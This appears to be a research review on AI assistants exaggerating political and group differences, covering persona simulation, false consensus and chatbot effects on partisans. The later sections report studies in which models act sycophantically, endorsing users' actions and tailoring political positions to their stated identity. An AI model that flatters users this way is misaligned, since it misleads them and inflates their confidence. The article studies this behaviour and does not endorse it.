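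A simple measure is the exaggeration ratio, which is the difference an assistant estimates between two groups divided by the difference surveys find. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and an assistant estimates 70% and 30%, the ratio is 2.

### How a small difference becomes a stereotype

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) offers a theory of why people exaggerate differences between groups. The theory, like Ahler and Sood's work, assumes that people associate a trait with a group when it is more common in that group than in others, even if it is rare in all of them. For example, only about 17% of people in Florida are elderly, but that is the age group in which the state differs most from the rest of the country, so people think of Floridians as older than they are.

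Bordalo and colleagues measure how much a trait stands out by dividing its share in the group by its share in the comparison group. People give too much weight to the traits with the highest ratios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. Supporters are 1.5 times as common in A as in B, and opponents are two-thirds as common. In one version of the theory, people's estimates are the true shares multiplied by these ratios, then rescaled to add up to 100%. For group A, multiplying gives 90 for supporters and about 27 for opponents, so after rescaling, people believe that 77% of A supports the policy. The same calculation gives 23% for B, so people believe the groups differ by 54 points when they actually differ by 20.

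The theory also predicts that beliefs about a group depend on what people compare it with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in a laboratory by showing participants one set of ordinary objects next to another. Changing only the second set changed participants' beliefs about the first. If assistants behave the same way, a user who asks how Republicans differ from Democrats may get a more exaggerated answer than one who asks about Republicans alone.

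A formula based on this theory describes how far people's beliefs about a group's average are from the truth:

believed mean of group A = (1 + γ) × true mean of A − γ × true mean of B

The number γ (gamma) measures the exaggeration. If it is 0, the belief is accurate, and if it is positive, people have the direction of the difference right but overestimate its size. The table applies the formula to two groups whose true means on a 7-point scale are 5 and 3. It assumes that γ is the same for both groups, so the exaggeration ratio is 1 + 2γ. The values of γ are averages for people's guesses and for OpenAI's GPT-4, from the study of political parties described below.

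| γ | Group A | Group B | Distance | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.44 (people) | 5.88 | 2.12 | 3.76 | 1.88 |
| 0.89 (GPT-4) | 6.78 | 1.22 | 5.56 | 2.78 |

### Where models place the parties

The two values of γ come from *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, on subjects such as health insurance, defence spending and abortion. Respondents had placed themselves and each party on a scale, nearly always one with 7 points. Jeoung and colleagues had six models from 2023 and 2024 place the parties on the same scales, 20 times each.

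All six assistants exaggerated the differences between groups more than people did. The average γ was 0.59 for Llama 3 8B, 0.76 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.86 for Llama 2 70B, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

γ varied widely between questions. GPT-4's was 0 on government aid to black Americans and 2.36 on abortion, and Llama 2's ranged from −1.14 to 4.18. This is partly because γ becomes very large when the parties barely differ. On whether women should have an equal role in society, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56, only 0.27 apart. People placed Republicans at 3.74, which is less than a point too high but gives a γ of 3.26. Without that question, people's average γ would fall from 0.44 to 0.13, while GPT-4's would rise to about 1.

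The average distance between the parties is less sensitive to such questions. Over the ten questions, Democrats and Republicans were actually 1.1 points apart. People placed them 1.5 points apart (an exaggeration ratio of 1.4), Llama 2 placed them 2.1 apart (2.0) and GPT-3.5 placed them 3.4 apart (3.2). Someone who began with the average human guess and adopted GPT-3.5's estimate instead would have ended up much further from the survey result.

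One weakness is that the models placed the party, but their answers were compared with where its supporters placed themselves. A party can take a more extreme position than its average supporter, so a model that places it at 6 when its supporters average 5 may be right about the party. But respondents also placed the party, so this doesn't explain why the models' answers were more extreme than the respondents' answers.

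The age of the data might explain the apparent exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues used a file that combines surveys from 1948 to 2020. Respondents judged the parties of their own time, but a model given no date will probably describe recent ones. The parties have moved apart since the earlier surveys, so even an accurate description of the parties as they were in 2024 could look exaggerated next to an average over several decades. A fairer test would use one recent survey and ask about the average supporter.

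There is also only limited evidence that models exaggerate for the reason Bordalo and colleagues give. Their theory predicts the largest errors where a group's most distinctive answer is not its most common one. Jeoung and colleagues compare two questions. When Republicans placed themselves between liberal and conservative, 6 was both their most common and their most distinctive answer, and the four models overestimated their average by at most 0.89 points. On defence spending, Republicans' most common answer was 4 and their most distinctive was 6, and the largest overestimate was 2.01 points. This fits the prediction, but it is only one pair of questions.

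Post-training may add to the exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues also questioned a version of Llama 2 from before human-feedback training. It placed the parties an average of 1.6 points apart, compared with 2.1 for the finished version. On three of the ten questions, the gap was exactly the same in both versions.

### Do warnings about stereotypes help?

Jeoung and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the exaggeration. They put a warning about stereotypes before the question, asked the model to give reasons for its answer, or showed the model its first answer with an explanation of the problem and asked it to revise.

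The study scored the results with a measure called κ (kappa), which is based on the answer that a model gave most disproportionately for Republicans. To calculate κ, divide that answer's share of the model's answers for Republicans by its share for Democrats, then divide the result by the share of real Republicans who gave it. A high κ means that the model relies on an answer that sets the parties apart but that few Republicans give.

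On the election survey, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, to 33 with the request for reasons and to 25 with the revision. κ fell by between 40% and 73% for GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. It hardly changed for Qwen, and it rose for Llama 3 with two of the three prompts.

The falls in κ may not be real. On five of the ten questions, asking for reasons reduced GPT-4's κ by a factor of almost exactly 3.5. The same drop would occur if GPT-4's answers had stayed the same and the researchers had collected five of them instead of 20, because the calculation adds one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If a model always gives a certain answer for Republicans and never gives it for Democrats, the ratio is 21 to 1 after 20 answers but only 6 to 1 after five, which is 3.5 times smaller. The paper reports 20 repetitions, so this explanation is only an inference from the pattern of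 the scores. But it is a good reason to doubt that the prompts work until someone checks whether they bring a model's answers closer to the survey averages.

### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

Much newer models also exaggerate when they role-play. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys, then had them answer the survey questions as each respondent. The table shows the exaggeration ratio for the distance between Democrats and Republicans.

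| Model | Online survey on climate, taxes and other policies | General Social Survey, 2024 | Survey on federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.76 | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.23 | – | – |

When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.09, so chance differences between samples can't explain these results.

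GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers tested in October 2026, was the most extreme of the three models, but they gave it only one survey. The views of its simulated partisans varied only 41% as much within each party as real partisans' views did. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in its answers as in people's. One possible reason is that GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for each simulated person in a single reply, which may have made the answers more consistent with each other. For the other two models, the researchers instead read off the probability of each answer to each question.

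The simulated people were also too consistent across subjects. A real person's opinion on climate policy is a fairly weak predictor of their opinion on health care for veterans. In the simulations, answers on unrelated subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the real surveys. Political scientists have long found such consistency mostly among people who follow politics closely, so the simulated members of both parties resembled committed partisans.

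Bang and colleagues tried telling the model that real people often hold mixed views, inventing a life story for each simulated person, and making the model's choices more random. These remedies lowered the correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person less predictable, so they did not solve the problem. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again ten days later, but with these remedies Qwen's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent. Adjusting the answers to match published results for each party removes the excess distance between the parties, but this requires already having those results.

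Bang and colleagues calculated the distance between the parties by averaging the answers of hundreds of simulated people, so their tests do not show what GPT-6.1-Sol would say if a user asked what percentage of Republicans support a carbon tax. Unlike role-played answers, models' estimates of percentages tend to spread opinion slightly too evenly, which would pull both parties' averages towards the middle and could make the parties look too close together. The results are more relevant to a user who asks an assistant to speak as a Republican, because the assistant will probably follow the party line more closely than most real Republicans do.

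### When background decides everything

Asking for percentages doesn't always prevent the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues described individual respondents to four models, sometimes asking for a single answer and sometimes for the probability of each answer. Their pooled results closely matched the General Social Survey, but with both methods the models generally overestimated how well people's backgrounds predict their opinions.

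Confidence in banks is the clearest example. Political views explained only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' answers, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Across seven political categories from left to right, the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24%. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's answers and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. An assistant with this bias could make a user think Americans are deeply divided on an issue where they differ little.

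A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and still get the national figure right, so accurate results for the whole public don't show that it describes each group well. If it portrays one party as too favourable towards banks and the other as too hostile, for example, the errors can cancel out when the parties are combined.

Chen and colleagues also compared the highest and lowest groups on each question. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the gap between these groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on American questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. In half of the American comparisons, the model ranked the wrong group highest. Larger models did no better, and on the American questions Sonnet linked opinions to background more strongly than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

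Some of this may come from small samples. Each question had only about a hundred simulated respondents, while the real figures came from the full surveys, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger in a small sample. The problem is worst for comparisons between countries, because a hundred people from 63 countries means one or two from each. It is much less serious for the banks example. With a hundred people in seven political categories, chance alone would make politics seem to explain about 6% of the variation, far below the 67% in that example.

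*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), found a similar reliance on party. About 30 models role-played respondents to a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans, with 30 questions on abortion, guns, immigration and other policy issues. Every model made larger errors about Republicans than about Democrats. GPT-5 mini's median error was 19 percentage points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 33 and 20. So a model that exaggerates the gap between the parties may be describing one much less accurately than the other. The draft also reports that nearly all the models overstated polarization, but its percentages are hard to interpret because it does not define the measure.

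The models had trouble predicting the views of people who don't fit the usual picture of their party. GPT-3.5 identified the majority view among Republicans on 80% of the questions, but among black Republicans on only half. The survey had just 121 black Republicans, and GPT-3.5's average error in percentage points was no larger for them than for other Republicans. Black Republicans may have been more evenly divided, which would make their majority view harder to predict.

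### Left and right in Chile, France and Brazil

Most of this research is about two American parties, which people write about constantly. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, studied three other countries. In an earlier exercise, 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. The French and Brazilian choices date from around those countries' 2022 presidential elections. The researchers described each person to models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families and had the models choose between the same proposals. They then mapped the real and simulated people, placing those who made similar choices close together.

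The simulated people were clustered in a small part of the map. In the main comparisons, the variance of their positions (the square of the standard deviation) was 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance among real people.

Whether the models exaggerated the political divide depends on how one measures it. In Chile, Qwen3-32B's simulated left and right were only 59% as far apart as the real left and right. But the variance among its simulated people was just 6.2% of the real variance, which makes their standard deviation about a quarter of the real one. Relative to that standard deviation, left and right were more than twice as far apart as in reality. This made it easier to tell which side someone was on from their choices and background. A statistical model could do so 67% of the time for real Chileans and 93% of the time for Qwen's simulated ones.

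Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also found that the proposals that divided real left-wing and right-wing Chileans were not the ones that divided the simulated Chileans. The correlation was about −0.44, so the model often had the left supporting what the right really supports. The prompt had given each person's political position only as a number. When the researchers labeled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to about 0.41 in Chile. It also rose from 0.49 to 0.83 in France and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil.

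The labels improved individual predictions much less, with choices matching the real person's only 3 to 4 percentage points more often. They also did not restore the variety of opinion, and in Chile the simulated people became even more alike. A model can associate left and right with the correct positions and still leave out most of the disagreement within each side. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the choices in the main experiments, so some apparent political opinions are only reactions to that order.

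### Race, gender and nationality

*Large language models cannot replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and describes two ways in which models get identity groups wrong. According to the summary in *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a model that speaks as a member of a group more often reflects what outsiders think of the group than what its members say about themselves, and this is worst for marginalised groups. Models also flatten groups, portraying their members as too similar to one another.

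The first of these errors is especially relevant to perception gaps because outsiders' second-order beliefs (what they think a group believes) are often wrong. A user who talks to a persona to understand another group may hear outsiders' misconceptions from what sounds like a member of that group.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that when five models wrote self-descriptions for simulated people, the descriptions for marginalised gender and ethnic groups were less varied and more likely to repeat the same patterns. A user who asks a model to simulate several members of one of these groups may therefore get much the same person each time.

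Models can also caricature groups when nobody asks for those groups' opinions. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), models wrote debates in several languages, and the researchers recorded which of five groups the models linked to negative stereotypes. In debates about terrorism, Arabs received more than 80% of these stereotypes in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language, compared with 20% under an even split. Western groups received almost none. The language of the prompt also affected which group was stereotyped most. In debates about women's rights, Llama 3 gave 85.5% of the stereotypes to Arabs in English but 70.6% to Indians in Hindi. There is no survey to compare these results with, so they have no exaggeration ratio, but they show which associations the models make by default.

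Models can also exaggerate differences between men and women. Shor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Neumann and others, which found that models overstated how much men and women disagree about the harms of misinformation.

Models don't exaggerate every difference. They made the 90 societies in Eriksson and colleagues' study seem more similar than they are, and generally did the same with the more and less worried groups in Kim and colleagues' study of climate opinions. Role-play alone can't explain why models exaggerate some differences and not others, since the climate study used it too. The subject probably matters, because people write far more about how Democrats and Republicans differ than about how everyday norms differ between two countries.

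## Do assistants repeat common misperceptions or side with the user?

Language models can predict what people wrongly believe about each other, and their estimates of public opinion can shift towards a view that appears in the prompt. Assistants could therefore mislead users by repeating a common misperception or by siding with the user, and an average error wouldn't reveal either problem. Suppose a user asks how many people would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. The public's estimate is 43%, but 69% say they would. An assistant that answered 43% would be repeating the public's mistake, and one that gave a higher figure to users who are willing to pay than to users who aren't would be siding with the user. Researchers have so far tested for these problems only indirectly.

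### Predicting the public's mistake

Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict the climate misperception in each of 125 countries. The models estimated people's beliefs about what share of their country's population would pay, and the researchers compared these estimates with the average guesses in the Global Climate Change Survey. The simplest prompt named only the country. The fullest prompt added facts such as average age, income and temperature, and the share of people who had actually said they would pay. All figures in the table are percentage points.

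| Model | Average error, country name only | Average error, all information | Predicted perception gap, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 4.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 7.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| Survey | – | – | 28.7 |

With all the information, Claude was about as accurate as conventional statistical models fitted to the survey data. The same information made GPT-4o mini and Gemini less accurate. Their predictions stayed too close to the true level of support, understating people's misperceptions by half.

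The errors were larger for poorer countries and for countries where fewer people use the internet, probably because the models were trained on less text from those countries. National income per person accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in a model's errors, depending on the model.

Claude's small error when given only the country name doesn't show that it could tell which countries have the largest misperceptions, because people's guesses don't vary much from one country to another. The conventional models explained 59% of that variation and missed by just under 5 points. This implies that someone who gave the true worldwide average guess for every country would miss by roughly 7 points, slightly less than Claude did.

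### Inference or memory?

The survey's results came out in early 2024, so some of the models could have memorised them. Powdthavee and Geiger told the models to ignore any surveys they had seen. Because the models might not have complied, the researchers also changed the information in the prompt to see what the predictions depended on.

Leaving out the share of people who would pay raised Claude's average error by 1.5 points and Llama's by 2.2, which suggests both models had been using it. The researchers then swapped the names on rich and poor countries' data. If the models had been predicting from memory, their predictions should have followed the names, but the errors changed by less than a point.

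In another test, they replaced the true share with a false one. The false figure was 15% for countries where at least half the population would pay, and 75% for the others. The average error rose by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. Claude's rose by 0.8, which could be due to chance.

Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models mostly inferred their answers from the information in the prompt. The results with false figures don't fit that conclusion well. Since worldwide support is 69%, the false figure must have been 15% for a great many countries. A model that started from 15% and adjusted downward would have missed by nearly 30 points in a typical country. Claude's error hardly changed, so it seems to have relied mainly on something else, perhaps a general expectation that people guess around 40%.

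The models' training cutoffs are better evidence that they weren't repeating memorized results. GPT-4o mini's training text ended in October 2023, before the results came out, yet when given only the country name it did nearly as well as Claude, whose training text ended in July 2024. Gemini had the most recent training text and made the largest errors. But all four models could have learned from earlier research that people tend to underestimate support for climate action.

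### Which figure does the user get?

These tests show that models can predict the misperception, but they don't show which number a model gives a user who asks about actual support. The prompt explicitly asked for people's beliefs about others, and the fullest version included the true level of support. A user who simply asks how many people would pay doesn't ask about those beliefs or provide the true figure.

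A model that can predict the misperception may also be good at distinguishing it from what people actually believe. But the model learned about public opinion partly from people who share the misperception. For example, it may have learned a columnist's claim that voters will never pay for climate policy along with the polls that contradict it.

Asking the same model both questions, in separate conversations, would help settle this. If it answered 43% when asked about actual support, it would probably be repeating the public's mistake. An answer of 55% would be harder to interpret, because models also tend to make opinion look more evenly divided than it is.

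Jeoung and colleagues tested models that placed American Democrats and Republicans further apart than people did, so the models were not simply repeating the average person's guess.

### Personas that share partisans' mistakes

A model playing a persona should make the same mistakes as the person it imitates. Democrats in the survey by Santos and colleagues greatly overestimated Republicans' support for undemocratic practices, so a model playing a typical Democrat should overestimate it too. But a user who took the model's answer as a fact about Republicans would be badly misinformed.

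In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested whether personas played by language models reproduce people's misperceptions of what others believe. They had models write long life stories in the form of interviews, matched the stories to real survey respondents, and had models answer questions as the people in the stories. For comparison, they tried short lists of background facts and a method in which GPT-4o worked from an expert-style analysis of each person. Apart from GPT-4o, the models had not gone through post-training.

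One test repeated Moore-Berg and colleagues' work on meta-perceptions. The table shows some results for Republicans, on the study's rating scale. A positive number means they exaggerated how the other side sees the two parties.

| Source of the answers | Meta-perception gap |
|---|---|
| Real people | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with background facts | 4.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with a life story | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with background facts | −0.77 |
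| Llama 3.1 70B with a life story | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o with an expert-style analysis | 0.41 |

The life stories brought both open models close to the human figure. Given only background facts, one model exaggerated almost four times as much as real people, and the other erred in the opposite direction. Users are more likely to type "a 45-year-old Republican" than a long life story, so the personas they get will be closer to these less reliable ones.

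GPT-4o's personas were also too similar to one another. In a test of whether each party expects the other to subvert democracy, the average gap for Democrats was nearly the same as among real people (0.46 compared with 0.445). But the personas varied so little that this gap was 3.6 times their standard deviation, compared with 1.9 times for people.

### Do models expect others to agree?

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024), an early test of false consensus in models, used four stories from Ross, Greene and House (1977). In one, a class votes on whether to write term papers individually or in groups. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral each played 40 American and Korean students.

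When the models could choose freely, most gave nearly the same answer every time. GPT-4 chose individual papers for all 40 students, which left no opposing group to compare them with. The researchers therefore told each model which option its student had chosen and asked what percentage of the public would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for an option was when the student had chosen that option rather than the alternative.

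| | Term paper | Supermarket advert | Traffic ticket | Space research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| People (1977) | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 |

All four models showed some false consensus, but much less consistently than people did. The effect was also easy to reverse by including an argument against the student's choice in the supermarket story, which changed GPT-4's difference from 8.3 to −9.5 and Claude's from 25.5 to −29.5. These models' estimates of public opinion apparently depended on which argument was in the prompt. Users supply that kind of argument when they explain their views to an assistant, although in Choi and colleagues' study the choice was made by a character the model was playing, not by the user.

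Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) later tested more models on far more subjects in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would agree. The two answers matched about 90% of the time.

A model that shares the majority's view should give the same answer for its own view and for its prediction of what most people believe, so matching answers alone do not show false consensus. A model shows false consensus when it holds a minority view but predicts that most people share it. Suppose a model's own view and its prediction each match the human majority on 80% of statements, roughly as GPT-4's did. If the two answers differ on 10% of statements, the model will wrongly predict that most people agree with it on three-quarters of the statements where it holds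 a minority view.

Some of those errors may have another cause, such as misunderstanding the statement, which would make both answers wrong. An average of only 23 people rated each statement, so the human majority was also uncertain for some of them. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and a few more participants could have changed the result. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with that statement but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so models can predict a majority opinion that differs from their own answer.

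Groups of models also agree with each other too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups reached identical final answers more often than human groups did. When the researchers changed the details of the problem so the models couldn't rely on a memorised solution, the groups still agreed almost completely, usually on a wrong answer. In reasoning mode, agreement stayed high even when the models couldn't see each other's answers, so persuasion can't explain it. If a user asks an assistant to simulate a debate among ordinary people, the simulation may therefore end in agreement where real people would still disagree.

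### Siding with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the human consensus there was against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

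That forum's commenters are not a representative sample of the public. But someone told by an assistant that they did nothing wrong could easily conclude that most people would agree. In the experiments, which had 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. The results don't show whether participants also came to expect more agreement from others.

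An assistant can also adapt its answers to what it infers about a user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separately varied whether users stated an opinion and whether they stated an identity, and found that both can shift the political position a model takes. When a user says only that they are a Republican, for example, the model has to infer what Republicans think in order to agree with them. If it overestimates how extreme Republicans are, the answer it tailors to the user will reflect that exaggeration.

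But a model's own position is different from its estimate of what the public thinks, and no study appears to have tested whether that estimate changes with the user's stated view. Researchers could ask an assistant what percentage of people would pay for climate action after the user says they would pay, says they would not, or gives no view. If the estimate is higher for users who would pay than for those who would not, the assistant is overstating how many people agree with at least one of the groups.

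### Does a flattering chatbot make people feel more widely shared in their views?

Experiments on users have mostly measured how strongly people hold their own views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants on four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These ratings show how people think they compare with others, not whether they think others agree with them.

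The chatbots affected attitudes by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. If the same applies to beliefs about the public, an assistant that mentions only the polls a user would like will do more harm than one that compliments the user.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how selective evidence can make even a rational person overconfident. Someone who asks for evidence about their theory will expect the examples to reflect the world. If the assistant picks examples that fit the theory, each one looks like new confirmation. In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used an ordinary version of GPT became more confident, by an average of 5.4 points, but got no closer to the right answer. A user who believes that few people would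 pay for climate action could become surer of it in the same way.

The most direct evidence on perceived agreement is more encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,510 Americans to make a series of decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. Afterwards they guessed how other participants had chosen and could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

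Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards one option gave higher estimates of how many others had chosen it, by about 0.55 standard deviations, which is the pattern false consensus would produce. An ordinary chatbot narrowed this difference by 0.11 standard deviations, or about a fifth, after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Without that adjustment, the reduction was 0.07 and only marginally significant. A chatbot told to make users feel confident in their leaning left the difference almost unchanged.

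The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. But the remaining 38% supported the other choice, which may have reminded users that other people would choose differently. Participants' own choices also moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that these choices would move apart.

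A smaller difference between the two groups' guesses does not prove that the guesses became more accurate. A person's own choice is some evidence of what others will choose, so even well-informed people on the two sides might guess differently. Most of the decisions were also about money rather than politics, where people may care more about being in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm on such subjects, but they note that Rathje and colleagues found effects on political attitudes only from deliberately agreeable or disagreeable chatbots, not from standard models.

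## What happens to people's beliefs after they talk to an AI?

Talking to an AI for a few minutes can change what people think others believe. Only one experiment appears to have compared people's guesses with real opinions before and after such a conversation. The guesses became more accurate, even though the AI played a supporter of the other party and exaggerated that party's views. These conversations also produce warmer feelings, which mostly fade within a week. Nobody appears to have tested the more ordinary situation of someone asking an assistant what the public thinks.

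Most experiments with chatbots measure people's own opinions, their feelings about opponents or their beliefs about facts. These experiments are only indirect evidence about perception gaps, because an AI can change someone's opinion of immigration without changing what they think Republicans believe about it.

### A distorted chatbot that still helped

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, report five studies with 3,960 American partisans. "Synthetic contact" is their name for talking to a chatbot that represents the other party. Only one study measured beliefs about others. Its 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated their agreement with six statements about green consumer habits, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was about being willing to accept inconvenience for the environment. Participants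 also guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. They then spent ten minutes asking the chatbot about environmental policy, and guessed again.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told it that it was an American consumer who identified as a Republican (or a Democrat), but didn't give it any positions to defend. To measure its positions, they gave it the same six statements and averaged the five possible answers, weighted by how likely the model was to choose each one. Participants never saw these scores.

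| | Republicans' views | Democrats' views |
|---|---|---|
| Party supporters' own average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| The other party's average guess | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| The chatbot's position | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Error in the average guess | 1.57 too low | 0.19 too low |
| Error in the chatbot's position | 0.64 too low | 0.43 too high |

The midpoint of the scale is 3, so Democrats thought the typical Republican rejected green consumption, when the average Republican mildly favoured it. The chatbot was almost exactly neutral. A Democrat who took it as typical of Republicans would still have underestimated their support, but by less than half as much as before.

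Both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented, but they exaggerated the gap between the parties less than Democrats and Republicans themselves did. The parties were actually 0.42 points apart. The chatbots were 1.49 points apart, an exaggeration ratio of about 3.5, while the parties' guesses about each other were 1.80 points apart, a ratio of 4.3.

Republicans' measured accuracy about Democrats rose after the conversation, even though their average guess had been only 0.19 points off and the chatbot was 0.43 off. This is possible because Lira Luttges and colleagues scored accuracy by averaging how far each participant's guess was from the other party's true average, in either direction, so guesses that were too high didn't cancel out guesses that were too low. By this measure, the average error fell from 0.70 points to 0.54 for Republicans and from 1.68 to 1.05 for Democrats.

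The Republicans' average miss of 0.70 was much larger than the 0.19 error in their average guess because some guessed too high and others too low. Those errors cancel out in the average guess but not in the average miss. For example, if two Republicans guess 3.15 and 4.95 when the truth is 4.15, their average guess of 4.05 is only 0.10 too low, but one is wrong by 1.00 and the other by 0.80. If both then adopt the chatbot's position of 4.58, each becomes more accurate, with an error of 0.43, even though their average guess is now further from the truth.

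The chatbot was therefore less accurate than the average of Republicans' guesses but more accurate than the typical Republican. The average error doesn't show whether Republicans as a group ended up overestimating how green Democrats are, or whether some people became less accurate. If the guesses followed a bell curve, roughly a third of Republicans and a sixth of Democrats started out closer to the truth than the chatbot, and trusting it completely would have made them less accurate.

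Most participants probably didn't trust the chatbot completely. If they had all adopted its position, the average error would have fallen to 0.64 among Democrats and 0.43 among Republicans. The actual improvement was about 60% as large in both parties.

### Did the conversation cause the improvement?

Everyone in the belief study talked to the chatbot, so there was no control group. People might answer more accurately the second time just because they have thought about the question for longer or guessed that the study is about stereotypes. Lira Luttges and colleagues accept that the gains in accuracy deserve more caution than the results from their randomized experiments.

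The researchers used the transcripts to measure how closely the chatbot's messages matched the six statements in meaning. Democrats whose conversations came closer to the statements improved more, though the correlation was weak (0.19). Republicans showed no such relationship (−0.04). The conversation therefore plausibly taught Democrats something about Republicans, but the Republicans' smaller improvement might have happened without it.

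None of the five studies included a group that only saw the survey figures. A Democrat who read that Republicans average 3.73 would have had the right answer in a few seconds, while the average Democrat was still off by more than a point after ten minutes with the chatbot. People may find a conversation more convincing or more memorable than a number, but this research doesn't show that they do.

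Some evidence comes from research into people's own views. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found, in two trials with 811 and 838 Americans, that chatbots reduced polarization about as well as static text did, and about as well as people with a financial incentive to succeed. The chatbots did better on enjoyment and on some measures of feelings towards the other side. If beliefs about others work the same way, a sentence stating how many people actually hold a view might correct misperceptions as well as a conversation would.

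The figures treated as the truth are also open to question. They came from 252 Republicans and 248 Democrats on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Republicans there may be more environmentally minded than Republicans elsewhere, and people in both parties may overstate how environmentally responsible they are. If the true Republican average were 3.1, the chatbot's estimate would have been almost exactly right, while Democrats' estimates would still have been far too low.

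### Warmer feelings and real conversations

The other four studies measured participants' feelings and choices, but not what they believed about the other party. Three of them had proper control groups for the effect of the conversation, so there is better evidence on whether these conversations change warmth toward the other party than on whether they make beliefs about it more accurate.

In the belief study, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose from 22.6 to about 27.8, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 35.9 to about 39.5. About half of the participants felt warmer afterwards. Democrats whose guesses improved more also tended to show a larger increase in warmth (a correlation of 0.22), but among Republicans the two changes were unrelated.

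In a later randomized experiment with 679 Democrats, those who talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, compared with 17.0 for those who argued with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better and 17.1 for those who played the arcade game Space Invaders. The last two ratings were nearly the same, so chatting with an AI did not by itself make a difference.

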